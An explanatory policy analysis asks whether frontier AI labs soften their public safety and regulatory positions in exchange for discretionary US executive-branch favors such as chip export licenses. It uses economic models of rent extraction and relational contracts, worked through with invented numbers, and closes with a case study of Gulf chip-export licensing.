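# Regulatory goodwill as an implicit bargain between AI labs and the US executive branch

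## What AI companies need from the executive branch, and what the bargain claim says

American AI companies depend on the US executive branch for decisions that can be worth billions of dollars to them. Officials decide whether a company may export advanced chips, how soon a data center gets its federal permits, and whether the federal government sues a state over its AI law. Since June 2026, they have also had a lot of influence over how powerful new models are released to the public. A recurring suspicion is that, because of this dependence, companies soften what they say about safety and regulation and officials keep granting what they need, without anyone ever proposing the trade aloud.

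An implicit bargain is an unspoken exchange in which a company tempers its public positions and the executive branch keeps granting it favorable decisions, each expecting the other to continue. The company wants regulatory goodwill, which means being viewed favorably by the officials who have discretion over decisions it needs.

The suspicion that such a bargain exists is hard to check because companies go quiet for many reasons. A lab may have changed its mind about regulation, agree with the president, or want to avoid the cost of regulation. Companies may also be influencing what the government does.

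### The companies and the officials

The frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Their models run on specialized chips. Nvidia is the dominant designer, and AMD is a smaller rival. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle fill data centers with the chips and rent out the computing power. Google also designs chips and runs a cloud business.

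These companies do not all want the same things from Washington. Nvidia earns more when it can sell chips to more countries, while a lab that competes with Chinese developers may prefer that those developers cannot buy them. So a lab that calls for tighter chip controls might be defying the administration at some risk, pursuing its own commercial interests, or both.

The Commerce Department matters most on the government side. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues export licenses, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, buys AI systems and reviews some export applications. The Justice Department enforces antitrust law and can sue states. The Energy Department can offer federal land for data centers and has some influence over how fast they connect to the grid. The White House oversees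 all of these departments and often deals with the companies directly.

Who actually holds the power has shifted from month to month. In June 2026, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, much of it lay with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had just put Anthropic's newest models under export controls, and with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department does not directly oversee AI testing at all. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, two Silicon Valley figures who had been key architects of the administration's AI agenda, had stepped back or were about to leave. In October President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, but did not specify its powers, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) pointed out. (The name follows a September order, described in the White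 House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in official use. Newer federal documents therefore refer to "SI".)

The companies' leaders change too. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, resigned as chief executive in November 2026, and Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader* that the finance chief had taken over for the interim. An unspoken understanding is fragile when the people who share it keep changing, which is one reason to be wary of any account in which a single bargain lasts for years.

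### The decisions officials control

An export license is permission from the Commerce Department to send a controlled item, such as an advanced AI chip, to a given country or buyer. It is the standard example of a discretionary approval, which is a license, permit, waiver or clearance that officials may grant, delay, condition or refuse with few binding criteria. The companies also want federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Preemption ultimately depends on Congress and the courts, so the executive branch cannot grant it alone, but it can help by pressing Congress to act or by suing states.

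| Decision | Office that makes it | Who formally applies | Can officials reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| License to export AI chips | Commerce (BIS); Defense, Energy and State may review | The exporter, such as a chip or server company | Yes, without notice |
| Which chips and countries need a license | Commerce, by rule | Nobody | Yes, by a new rule, without public comment |
| Export controls on an AI model | Commerce | Nobody; Commerce imposes them on the developer | Yes; Commerce imposed and lifted controls on Anthropic within June 2026 |
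| Review of a new model before release | White House and several agencies | The developer, formally as a volunteer | No formal approval exists to revoke, but export controls can follow |
| Place in the American AI Exports Program | Commerce | Industry-led groups of companies | A place guarantees no benefit in the first place |
| Federal AI contracts | Defense and other purchasing agencies | The lab or a reseller | Usually, within contract law and subject to the courts |
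| Energy permits and federal sites for data centers | Energy and other agencies, depending on the site | The data-center developer or a utility | Varies by permit |
| Lawsuits against state AI laws | Justice | Nobody | Yes; Justice can drop a suit |

Labs are mostly absent from the chip row. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 750*, the licensing procedure in the federal export regulations, the exporter must be the licensee in an export transaction. A lab that wants computing power in a Gulf data center therefore usually depends on another company's application, and any goodwill the lab earns has to help that company get its license. This makes the supposed exchange less direct than the word "bargain" suggests, and harder to trace.

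Controls on models affect the labs directly. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to thirty days before release. The Al Habtoor Research Centre notes that the order explicitly disclaims any mandatory licensing. Yet ten days after the order, Commerce directed Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals, including its own non-American employees, away from two new models. Commerce lifted those controls on June 30, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls what the labs now face de facto licensing without explicit authority from Congress, but a White House official told CNBC, in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that the government gives no approvals for releases.

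Unlike the other rows, which concern permission, the exports program offers companies active help. EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia Among More Than Two Dozen AI* (2026) describes a Commerce notice that lets officials give selected export packages priority advocacy, help with license review and referrals for financing if they judge that this serves US interests.

### Why discretion gives leverage

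Officials have the most leverage over a company when they can choose whether to approve its application. If an official must approve any application that meets ten listed conditions, a company that meets them gets its approval whatever its chief executive has said in public, and it can go to court if the official refuses. A flat ban also gives officials little to bargain with, because they must refuse supporters and critics alike.

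In January 2026 Commerce moved some chip sales to China into that middle ground. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips with case-by-case review. The applicant has to certify, among other things, that American customers will not wait longer for their orders, that its shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of its shipments to US customers, and that an independent American lab will test the chips. Meeting these conditions qualifies a company for what BIS calls a "discretionary case-by-case licensing policy", but does not entitle it to a license. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default.

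Officials also have discretion over timing. *Part 750* sets a limit of 90 days for resolving an application or referring it to the president, but the clock can stop while BIS checks on the buyer, waits for another government's assurances or negotiates conditions with the applicant. If the reviewing departments disagree, the dispute can go through three interagency committees and then to the president. Even after approval, BIS may revise, suspend or revoke any license "without notice". In a 2011 notice amending the *Export Administration Regulations*, the bureau explained that it can do so without a violation, and that a foreign policy interest arising later is sufficient reason.

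Courts offer companies less protection from export controls than from most federal regulation. A provision in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* exempts export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which ordinarily requires agencies to take public comment before issuing a rule and lets people challenge arbitrary decisions in court. Commerce used its export-control authority again in November 2026, when it began requiring licenses for advanced AI chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies had no chance to comment beforehand and had 90 days to obtain licenses for pending sales, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

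This power has limits. BIS must tell a refused applicant the legal basis for the refusal and, where national security allows, the specific considerations behind it. The applicant can respond and then appeal. The Constitution still applies despite the exemption, so a company could argue that officials had punished it for its speech. There is also a reasonable case for discretion, because intelligence about a buyer changes and officials cannot always publish what they know. An implicit bargain requires discretion, but the existence of discretion does not show that there is a bargain.

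Made-up numbers can illustrate why even a vague worry about retaliation could matter. If an approval is worth $5 billion to a company, and a critical speech raises the chance of refusal by one percentage point, the speech has an expected cost of $50 million. That cost rises with the company's exposure, which is how much it stands to lose if the executive turns against it. The company only has to be unable to rule out retaliation for the worry to matter. Retaliation is harder to rule out when, as Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* put it, the administration acts through "case-by-case interventions without clear rules".

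People in the industry describe such a worry. In June, The Next Web (2026) relayed a Politico report that industry representatives were afraid to press the White House for clarity because aggressive lobbying might bring export controls or other retaliation (adverse government action taken because of what a company said). One adviser to the labs described them as "walking on eggshells". The account is anonymous and second-hand, and the fear it describes may or may not have changed what anyone said.

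Officials have been more open. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, agreed in an October interview that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, and mentioned Justice Department enforcement as another tool (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). His example, though, was Anthropic's alleged refusal to pull back a model after someone had bypassed its safeguards, which is a dispute over conduct. A company that fears punishment for ignoring a safety request is being regulated, however informally, whereas the bargain claim requires that companies fear punishment for what they say.

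### Three strengths of the claim

The weakest version of the claim is that companies avoid criticizing officials. This is probably true of most large firms under most governments, and by itself it does the public fairly little harm. A stronger version is that companies drop or soften policy positions. For example, a lab that once asked for binding safety rules might stop asking, or ask for something vaguer. That would matter much more, because legislators get a large part of what they know about the risks from the labs. Both are forms of self-censorship, which means withholding or softening a statement for fear of its consequences.

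The strongest version of the bargain claim is that companies change how they build or release models to stay in the administration's favor. This version is also the hardest to test, because the government now makes such requests openly. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model after the administration asked it to, and complying with an explicit request is not an implicit bargain. The following sections therefore test mainly for withheld criticism and softened policy.

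Several other arrangements can look like an implicit bargain from outside. Bribery is the crime of giving an official something of value in return for an official act, and a company that merely keeps quiet has given the official nothing of that kind. An explicit deal has terms that people can read. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed one with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, who promised internal controls, outside auditors and board committees to read the auditors' reports. Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Companies could sign a public accord and also observe an unspoken bargain, but the accord is not evidence of the bargain.

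In ordinary lobbying, a company argues for what it wants in a meeting or a filing, whereas the implicit bargain concerns arguments that a company would otherwise make but withholds. Regulatory capture is the hardest practice to distinguish from this bargain. Under capture, companies shape government decisions to suit themselves and don't need to hide their views, because those views are prevailing. A quiet lab and a lenient administration are consistent with both capture and the bargain. Telling the two apart would require knowing what the lab would have said if it wanted nothing from the government, which nobody can observe directly.

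### What each kind of evidence can show

Approval records can show that a company got what it wanted and whether the approval came soon after the company changed its tone, but not that the change in tone was the reason. Commerce also keeps individual license applications confidential, so outsiders see the announced approvals but miss most of the refusals and delays.

Company documents are better evidence of what changed. The most useful is the policy submission, a company's formal written answer to a government request for comment. Each submission is dated and names the company, so a reader can compare the company's texts from different years. The comparison doesn't show why the text changed. Companies also write submissions for the administration that requested them, and some tailoring to that audience is normal advocacy.

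Comparisons between companies give better evidence about causes. If companies with more exposure soften their positions more than companies with less, that supports the claim. But exposure and commercial interest tend to be correlated. Nvidia has the most to lose from an unfriendly Commerce Department and also the most to gain from looser chip rules, so its opposition to strict rules would look the same if it had no fear of the department. The informative cases are those where the two motives would lead a company to take different positions, and there are few frontier labs to draw them from.

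Courts can compel testimony and documents that journalists can't get, and a judge can find that officials acted because of a company's speech. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, a court issued a preliminary injunction against sanctions on the company. EFF, a digital-rights group that filed a brief against the sanctions, estimated that they would have cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars. But a preliminary ruling rests on what a party is likely to prove. Even a final finding that officials retaliated against a company for speaking up would show only that other companies had reason to fear doing the same, not that any of them kept silent.

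Testimony from insiders is the only direct evidence of motive. These insiders often speak anonymously, may have quarreled with their employer, and saw only some of the meetings. It is also hard for them to observe a company's choice to stay silent, unless somebody wrote down what it decided not to say.

Other industries that depend on discretionary approvals have longer records, sometimes with enough companies and changes of administration for proper statistics. Researchers can use these records to show that firms in those industries adjust their speech to please officials, and to estimate by how much. Applying the result to AI takes some care because some labs built their reputations on warning that their own product might be catastrophic. No bank or broadcaster did that, so silence may harm a lab more than it would harm them.

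## How an unspoken exchange of favors for silence could work

Neither side can enforce an unspoken bargain. A company that keeps quiet for a year can't sue if its export license never arrives, and officials who approve the license can't stop the company's chief executive from criticizing them a week later. Before frontier labs existed, economists and lawyers had already explained most of why either side would keep to such a bargain anyway, in studies of campaign donations, state-owned firms, internet regulation and car factories.

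### Paying to be left alone

In *"Pay to Play" Politics Examined, with Lessons for Campaign-Finance Reform*, the law professor McChesney (2002) argued that in much of political influence, politicians threaten to impose a cost on an industry and then hold back for a price. He called this rent extraction ("rent" here means returns from politics rather than the market). People usually picture companies paying for special favors instead, such as a law that keeps out competitors.

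McChesney's main example is a tax on beer. If Congress considers a one-dollar tax on each six-pack, brewers expect to sell less and earn less on what they sell. They will pay anything up to that loss to make the proposal go away, and the money goes to campaign funds instead of to the Treasury, where the tax would have gone. Congress never has to pass the tax. He says politicians call such a proposal a "milker bill".

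McChesney was arguing against limits on campaign donations, and he expected firms under such limits to find other ways to reward politicians. For example, he suggested that a firm could get tax relief in return for "agreeing to remain silent" when politicians propose laws to help unions organize its plants. This is very close to the bargain claim, although he offered it as something easy to imagine and gave no actual case. Silence has the advantages of requiring no cash and not being covered by any disclosure law.

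Extraction is easier when the targets are few and organized. McChesney pointed out that politicians could hardly collect 25 cents from each of 285 million Americans in return for dropping a one-dollar tax, but they can bargain with the National Rifle Association, which has already collected money from gun owners. The frontier labs are very easy to bargain with because there are only a few of them and officials know their chief executives.

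A chip license can be used as a threat much as a beer tax can, even though it is a benefit and not a burden, because where the law forbids a sale until officials permit it, refusing permission has the same effect on the company as a new ban. A more serious difficulty is that the official who can make a threat may not gain from it. A licensing officer at the Commerce Department, for example, gets nothing from a lab's silence about the president. McChesney's earlier article, *Rent extraction and rent creation in the economic theory of regulation* (1987), itself describes government as a network of individuals who each pursue their own interest. An exchange is therefore more plausible for decisions the White House makes itself, or where subordinates expect a reward for loyalty, than for routine licensing.

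### Favors in return for political benefits

Shleifer and Vishny (1994), in *Politicians and Firms*, modeled the favor side of the exchange. They wanted to explain why state-owned firms employ so many people they don't need, and proposed that the extra workers support the politicians who protect their jobs. In the model, a politician bargains with a firm's manager and can offer a subsidy in return for unneeded jobs. The politician gains from each job, but the subsidy hurts the politician politically because taxpayers and the finance ministry object to it.

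Selling the firm to private owners doesn't necessarily end the arrangement, because the politician can subsidize a private firm to do the same things. In principle, they wrote, "there is no magic line that separates firms from politicians". *The Costs of Political Influence* (Desai and Olofsgård, 2011) likewise modeled connected firms that receive economic favors at some cost to themselves.

The supposed bargain between labs and the executive branch follows Shleifer and Vishny's model, with silence replacing the extra jobs and a license replacing the subsidy. The AI version is easier to sustain because a license costs the Treasury nothing, so the finance officials who restrain the politician in the model have no reason to object. Resistance has to come from others, such as security officials who don't want the chips to leave the country.

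Politicians in the basic model never want to give up control over firms, and do so only once they give more weight to taxpayers' interests. By the same reasoning, officials who value approvals for the leverage they bring should be reluctant to make those approvals permanent.

### Threats in place of rules

Officials can also steer an industry without offering it anything. In *Agency Threats*, Wu (2011) defended regulators who use warnings in place of binding rules. Brito (2014) quotes Wu's definition at length in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*. The definition covers warning letters, official speeches and private meetings, as long as they give some warning of agency action.

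In one of Wu's examples, Michael Powell, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, gave a speech in 2004 telling internet providers to respect four "Internet Freedoms" of their users. The commission later investigated Madison River, a small telephone company that was allegedly blocking internet calls. Madison River made a "voluntary" payment of $15,000 and never conceded that it had done wrong or that the commission had authority over the matter. The speech worked, at least on Madison River, even though courts have since repeatedly found, according to Brito, that the commission had no power to issue regulations of that type.

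Wu thought that threats were best justified in industries that change quickly, because a formal rule would lock in an early guess for years and doing nothing would give up public oversight at a critical time. AI fits this description about as well as any industry. Brito replied that regulators have other options, since an agency that lacks facts can hold an inquiry and the law already allows emergency rules. He also objected that threats free regulators from the procedures that make their conduct predictable. Brito seems right about the other options, but they don't make threats any less tempting to officials.

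In an implicit bargain, unlike under an agency threat, a company has to work out for itself what officials want. Emil Michael's endorsement of export controls as a way to discipline labs comes close to a public threat in Wu's sense, but it concerned what labs do with their models. A lab could infer that officials might also discipline it for its speech, without anyone in the administration saying so.

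Lawsuits are a poor guide to how common such pressure is. *Ruling by bullying*, a study of regulatory threats against internet companies, observes that American legal standards for these threats emerged from unusual cases, in which an affected third party sued or a company resisted. An arrangement that suits both the company and the officials would rarely reach a court.

### Promises that no court enforces

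Businesses often rely on promises that no court can enforce. *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2001) defines relational contracts as informal agreements sustained by the value of the future relationship. For example, a supplier delivers good parts because it wants next year's order, even though the written contract doesn't define "good". Such promises have to be self-enforcing, meaning that neither side would gain by breaking them. Jonathan Levin and other economists have built formal models of when this works.

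Gibbons and Henderson (2012), in *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities*, give the simplest version. Someone earns C in each period of cooperation. Cheating brings in a larger amount, D, once, and after that the other side retaliates and the cheater earns only P per period. If r is the interest rate per period, cooperation pays when

r < (C − P) / (D − C).

The top of the fraction is what the cheater loses in every later period, and the bottom is what the cheater gains immediately. A patient party has a low r, so it gives more weight to the later losses and cooperates. The chance that the relationship will end anyway raises r and makes cheating more attractive.

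Gibbons and Henderson identify two problems in building such an arrangement, credibility and clarity. Credibility is whether each side believes the other will keep its promise, and clarity is whether each side understands what the promise is. They write that it may be "a heroic assumption" that the parties know which actions count as cooperating, especially early in a relationship. Baker and colleagues similarly note that the word "implicit" can suggest vagueness, although it is often important that both sides understand a relational contract clearly.

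Unspoken terms are unclear, which is a serious problem for the bargain claim. A lab that has never discussed terms with anyone can't be sure whether supporting tighter chip controls, for example, would count as a breach. It can learn from how officials react to it and to its competitors, or keep quiet when in doubt. Officials have a harder time because they don't know what a quiet lab would otherwise have said, so they can't easily tell whether they are getting anything in return for their favors.

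### A simple model

The same reasoning applies to a lab that is deciding whether to criticize the administration or to call for rules that officials dislike. Four quantities matter:

- v is what the company gains, once, from speaking out.
- b is what the government's favor is worth to the company in each period.
- p is the probability that speaking out costs the company the favor for good, starting next period.
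- d is the discount factor, or what a dollar next period is worth today.

A dollar in every future period is worth d + d² + d³ and so on, which adds up to d/(1 − d). The company therefore expects speaking out to cost it p × b × d/(1 − d), and it stays quiet when

p × b × d/(1 − d) > v.

This is Gibbons and Henderson's condition with p added, because a lab that speaks out may go unpunished. Their C − P is b here, their D − C is v, and their 1/r is d/(1 − d).

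Suppose, with invented numbers, that the favor is worth $50 million a quarter, that speaking out carries a 10% chance of losing it, and that d is 0.95. Then d/(1 − d) is 19, so the favor's future value is $950 million, and a 10% chance of losing that is worth $95 million. The company stays quiet unless speaking out is worth more than $95 million to it. (A discount factor of 0.95 a quarter is fairly impatient, but it leaves room for the chance that the favor would have ended anyway.)

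Few public statements are worth $95 million to the company that makes them. Speaking out might bring a law the company wants, or help it recruit researchers who care about safety. But most of the benefit of good regulation goes to other people, and v includes only the company's share. Each lab would also prefer that a competitor take the risk of speaking. A modest threat could therefore suppress statements that are worth a great deal to the public.

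The probability p is the extra risk a company takes by speaking, beyond the risk it would face if it stayed silent. If officials revoke licenses at random, p is zero and silence does not protect the company, however much it fears them.

### When officials would keep their side

Officials have their own calculation. Let s be what the company's silence is worth to them each period, c what it costs them to grant the favor, and g their own discount factor. If they keep the exchange going, they gain s − c every period. If they stop granting the favor, they enjoy one more period of silence for free and nothing after that. Continuing is better for them when

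g × s > c.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a quarter's silence is worth $10 million to officials and that granting the favor costs them $4 million in trouble with Congress or allies. At g = 0.95 they keep granting it, because 0.95 × $10 million is $9.5 million, which exceeds the $4 million cost. Officials who see only a one-in-three chance of being in office next quarter have a g of about 0.32. Silence is then worth about $3.2 million to them, less than the favor costs, so they stop granting it.

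If the administration already wants to grant the favor, c is zero or negative. For example, an administration that wants the world to run on American chips gains from approving chip exports, whatever Nvidia's customers say about it. It needs no silence in return, and punishing a critic would hurt its own policy. The bargain works best for decisions that officials mildly dislike or don't care about.

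A bargain differs from intimidation because it also requires officials to notice and reward a lab's silence. If a lab keeps quiet out of fear and officials do neither, its silence isn't part of a bargain. The public loses the same information either way, but proving an exchange would require evidence about the officials as well as the lab.

### What the model predicts

The same invented example shows how much the company's calculation can move.

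| Change to the example | Silence pays unless speaking out is worth more than |
|---|---|
| No change | $95 million |
| Four-fifths of the favor becomes permanent | $19 million |
| New officials would restore the favor after two years | about $32 million |
| The punishment of another company raises p from 0.1 to 0.3 | $285 million |

Officials lose leverage when they grant a favor permanently, because they can't take it back. A revocable approval, such as an export license, keeps the company dependent after officials grant it. A change in the rules themselves, such as the one for chips bound for the United Arab Emirates, can therefore affect leverage more than any single license does.

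Uncertainty about the criteria usually increases leverage, partly because it makes retaliation hard to prove. The US Supreme Court reasoned this way about a city ordinance that let a mayor decide applications from newspapers. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Time for Broadcasters to Call the FCC's Bluff*, the justices found that a rejected applicant could not show an unconstitutional motive, which pressured every newspaper to please the mayor. A review with no fixed end can have a similar effect. Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, points out that in the Federal Communications Commission's accelerated review of Disney's broadcast licenses, the company bears costs, and may adjust its behavior, before the commission rules on anything. The effect is limited, though, because once decisions look wholly arbitrary, silence no longer protects anyone and p falls.

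Officials also don't need to threaten anyone once they have punished one company. After the Pentagon's sanctions on Anthropic, every other lab could revise its estimate of p without hearing from the government. The estimate can also fall, for example if a court blocks the punishment or the punished company does well anyway. A punished lab that has lost a favor for good has nothing more to lose by talking, so officials who want its silence have to leave it some hope of getting the favor back.

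Silence should also end when v is unusually high. Gibbons and Henderson show that when the temptation to cheat varies from period to period, cooperation can survive ordinary temptations but end when one is extreme. A lab might stay silent through months of minor disputes, then speak up about a bill that would decide how it operates for a decade. Speaking up at that point would be compatible with a bargain that had held until then.

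### The rival explanations

All of this assumes that the company wants to speak, and most rival explanations amount to the claim that it doesn't. If v is zero or negative, the company stays quiet even when p is zero, so a bargain isn't needed to explain its silence.

| Explanation | Why the company opposes regulation or says little | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit bargain | It would say more if officials could not punish it | It speaks more freely when it needs fewer approvals, and it follows officials' wishes even at some commercial cost |
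| Commercial interest | Rules would cost it money | Its position follows its profits, whoever is in office, and it supports rules that mainly burden competitors |
| Sincere updating | Its leaders changed their minds about the risks or about China | The change follows new evidence, appears in private as well as in public, and outlasts the administration |
| Political agreement | Its leaders share the administration's outlook | Their views are older than the company's need for approvals, and they criticize officials who depart from that outlook |
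| Regulatory capture | The company helped to write the policy it praises | The company's position comes first and the government's follows |

When a lab argues against regulation under an administration that also opposes it, all five explanations predict much the same statements. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, shows officials and AI companies both arguing that safety rules would let China win, and says the argument persists because companies prefer freedom from oversight and politicians prefer simple stories. That explanation doesn't require anyone to be afraid of anyone else. But a lab that privately doubted the argument and wanted a license would say the same thing, and so would one whose leaders had sincerely come to fear China.

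Commercial interest and belief are hard to separate, even in principle. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that companies select leaders who believe in the benefits of advanced AI and stand to gain personally from building it. It predicts that they will lobby against restraint, which they would presumably do without pressure from Washington.

Capture is harder to identify because it can predict support for regulation as well as opposition. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) recounts the economist George Stigler's view that industries usually acquire the regulation they live under, and that it mainly benefits them. The chapter *Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* cites rules requiring regulators' approval for new trucking routes and new airlines, which protected existing firms. A lab that calls for strict licensing of frontier models may therefore be protecting its lead, so its call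 is weak evidence that it feels free to defy the government.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure capture by counting instances of 27 mechanisms in 100 news articles, and finds 249. The three most common justifications were the claim that regulation stifles innovation, the claim that it is red tape, and the national interest. The count shows that journalists report a lot of behavior that fits the paper's definition of capture, but it can't show who was influencing whom, because a lab trying to please this administration would use the same three justifications.

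### Observations that would separate them

The most useful evidence comes from cases where officials' leverage over a company changes but the company's business and beliefs do not. If a company becomes more outspoken soon after an approval becomes permanent, that supports the bargain explanation, since neither its profits from regulation nor its view of the risks has changed. The ideal case would be an approval that became permanent by accident or by court order, because officials who choose the timing may grant permanent approval to companies they already trust.

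Commercial interest does not easily explain why a lab would give up revenue to side with the administration, though its leaders may simply agree with the administration's position. Selective silence would also suggest a bargain. A lab protecting its favors should avoid subjects that officials are sensitive about but stay frank about others that matter just as much to its business, and a sincere change of mind gives no reason to expect that pattern.

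If a lab's internal memos contradict its public statements, the public statements are not sincere. Agreement between the two is weaker evidence that the lab's views are independent of its need for government approvals. People tend to come to believe what benefits them, and executives who find that disagreeing with officials hurts their company may stop disagreeing even in private. Their memos would then match their speeches, but dependence on approvals would still be part of the reason.

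A change in the government's position offers another test. If officials who had opposed regulation begin to ask for it, a lab that kept quiet to please them should start to support it too, while a lab that was protecting its profits should resist. A lab that sincerely believed in its position should keep it until the evidence changes. If the labs had captured the government, they should have changed position before the officials did. The order of public statements could still mislead, because companies often know an administration's plans well before it announces them.

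## Export licenses for AI chips in the Gulf

In July 2026 the Commerce Department stopped requiring licenses for AI chips going to certain named recipients in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), including OpenAI and xAI. Before then, it decided on each application separately. Officials rarely give up leverage over particular labs on a known date, so the change is a chance to test whether a lab speaks more freely when it needs one fewer approval. The test is imperfect, partly because labs in the Gulf mostly depend on licenses that other companies hold.

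### How a chip reaches a Gulf data center

Whether a chip needs an export license depends on the type of chip, the country and the recipient. The chip controls use the Commerce Department's existing lettered country groups. Group A includes close partners, and Group D includes countries that raise a specific concern, such as missile technology (D:4) or an arms embargo (D:5, which includes China). The UAE was in D:4 until July 2026, according to Commerce's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026). AI chips for Abu Dhabi needed a license because the UAE was in this group, which was meant for controlling rockets and drones.

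The exporter, often Nvidia or a server maker, applies to BIS and names the end users and the ultimate consignee, the party that will receive the chips abroad. BIS may attach security and reporting conditions to an approval. After delivery, the data center's owner installs the chips and rents out the computing power, often to a cloud company with customers of its own. A lab may become involved only when the computing power is rented out.

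According to Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025), BIS issued licenses in October 2025 for Nvidia to sell several billion dollars' worth of chips to American customers, including Oracle, for use in the UAE. Microsoft already had more than 21,000 Nvidia chips there under Biden-era licenses. Fortune (2025) quoted Microsoft as saying it used them to offer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so Anthropic's models were running on chips in the Gulf under Microsoft's licenses.

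Because of this indirectness, officials who held up a shipment to punish OpenAI would also hurt Nvidia, Oracle and an allied government, all of which would complain. A lab that speaks out should therefore be less likely to lose its Gulf chips than to face retaliation through something that affects it alone, such as export controls on its models.

Delay can still be expensive. Before the war with Iran, developers took about 22 months to connect a 100-megawatt data center in the UAE, compared with two years in the United States, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). A three-month licensing delay would erase that advantage. The first gigawatt of the main UAE project is priced at $30 billion, so at the same rate its first 200 megawatts would cost about $6 billion. With financing at 10% a year, six idle months would cost $300 million. The actual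 financing cost would be lower, because much of the $6 billion is for chips that nobody pays for until the license arrives, but lost sales would add to the total. Much of the loss would fall on the building's owner rather than the lab.

### From the Diffusion Rule to case-by-case deals

Under President Biden, officials slowed license approvals for the UAE while they worked on a worldwide system, according to NDTV's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE*. They approved some shipments toward the end of his term. In the same period, Microsoft formed a partnership with G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser. The deal depended largely on G42's promise to unwind its ties with China's Huawei.

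Commerce issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, in January 2025, days before Biden left office. It would have required licenses for advanced chips and for the weights (learned numbers) of the most advanced models. It put countries in tiers and capped chip sales to many, including the UAE, although companies could get around a national cap by accepting security commitments.

On May 13, 2025, Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to comply and on the eve of Trump's tour of the Gulf. But the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that Commerce had only stopped enforcing the rule, which remained in effect. Exporters relied on a press release for eighteen months, until Commerce formally removed most of the rule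 in November 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

After the US dropped the Diffusion Rule, older regulations still required approval for every sale of advanced chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Under the rule, a company would have known roughly how many chips a country could receive and which security commitments would raise the limit. Without it, companies had to find out what officials wanted. The repeal loosened controls for many countries, but in the Gulf it left more to officials' discretion.

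During the tour, the two presidents unveiled a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest such deployment outside the United States. (A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.) G42 is building the first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are also partners. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* (2025) cites press reports that the UAE would be allowed 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there.

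The administration required investment in exchange for the licenses. The UAE, whose economy Fortune put at about $540 billion a year, pledged $1.4 trillion for American projects. It also agreed to cut AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Stargate is a venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, so OpenAI stood to gain from that investment as well as from the chips.

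The licenses were slow to come. Asianet Newsable's *Howard Lutnick Pushes Back On Nvidia's Multi-Billion-Dollar UAE AI Chip Deal?* (2025) relayed a report that the deal was on hold at the start of October 2025, frustrating Nvidia's Jensen Huang and some White House officials. News of the licenses for American customers came about a week later. Just Security later wrote that Commerce reportedly approved sales only after pressing the UAE to fulfill its pledges.

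When Microsoft also received licenses, its president, Brad Smith, told CNBC that the company was "very grateful" to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to The Nightly's *Nvidia stock climbs as US approves chip sale to the UAE*. This suggests that executives regard an export license as something a particular person has done for them, though thanking an official is easy and doesn't mean a company is holding back criticism.

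On November 19 the U.S. Department of Commerce approved chip sales to G42 and to Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* left unclear whether the limit of 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips was shared, but *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) specifies that each company could buy up to 35,000. G42 had sought 100,000 a year and Humain had advertised 600,000 over three years, so G42 was approved for about a third of one year's request and Humain for about 6% of its total. Just Security estimates that 35,000 chips fill about 100 megawatts, so the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi needs about 350,000. By the summer of 2026, only a "first batch" of unknown size had reached G42.

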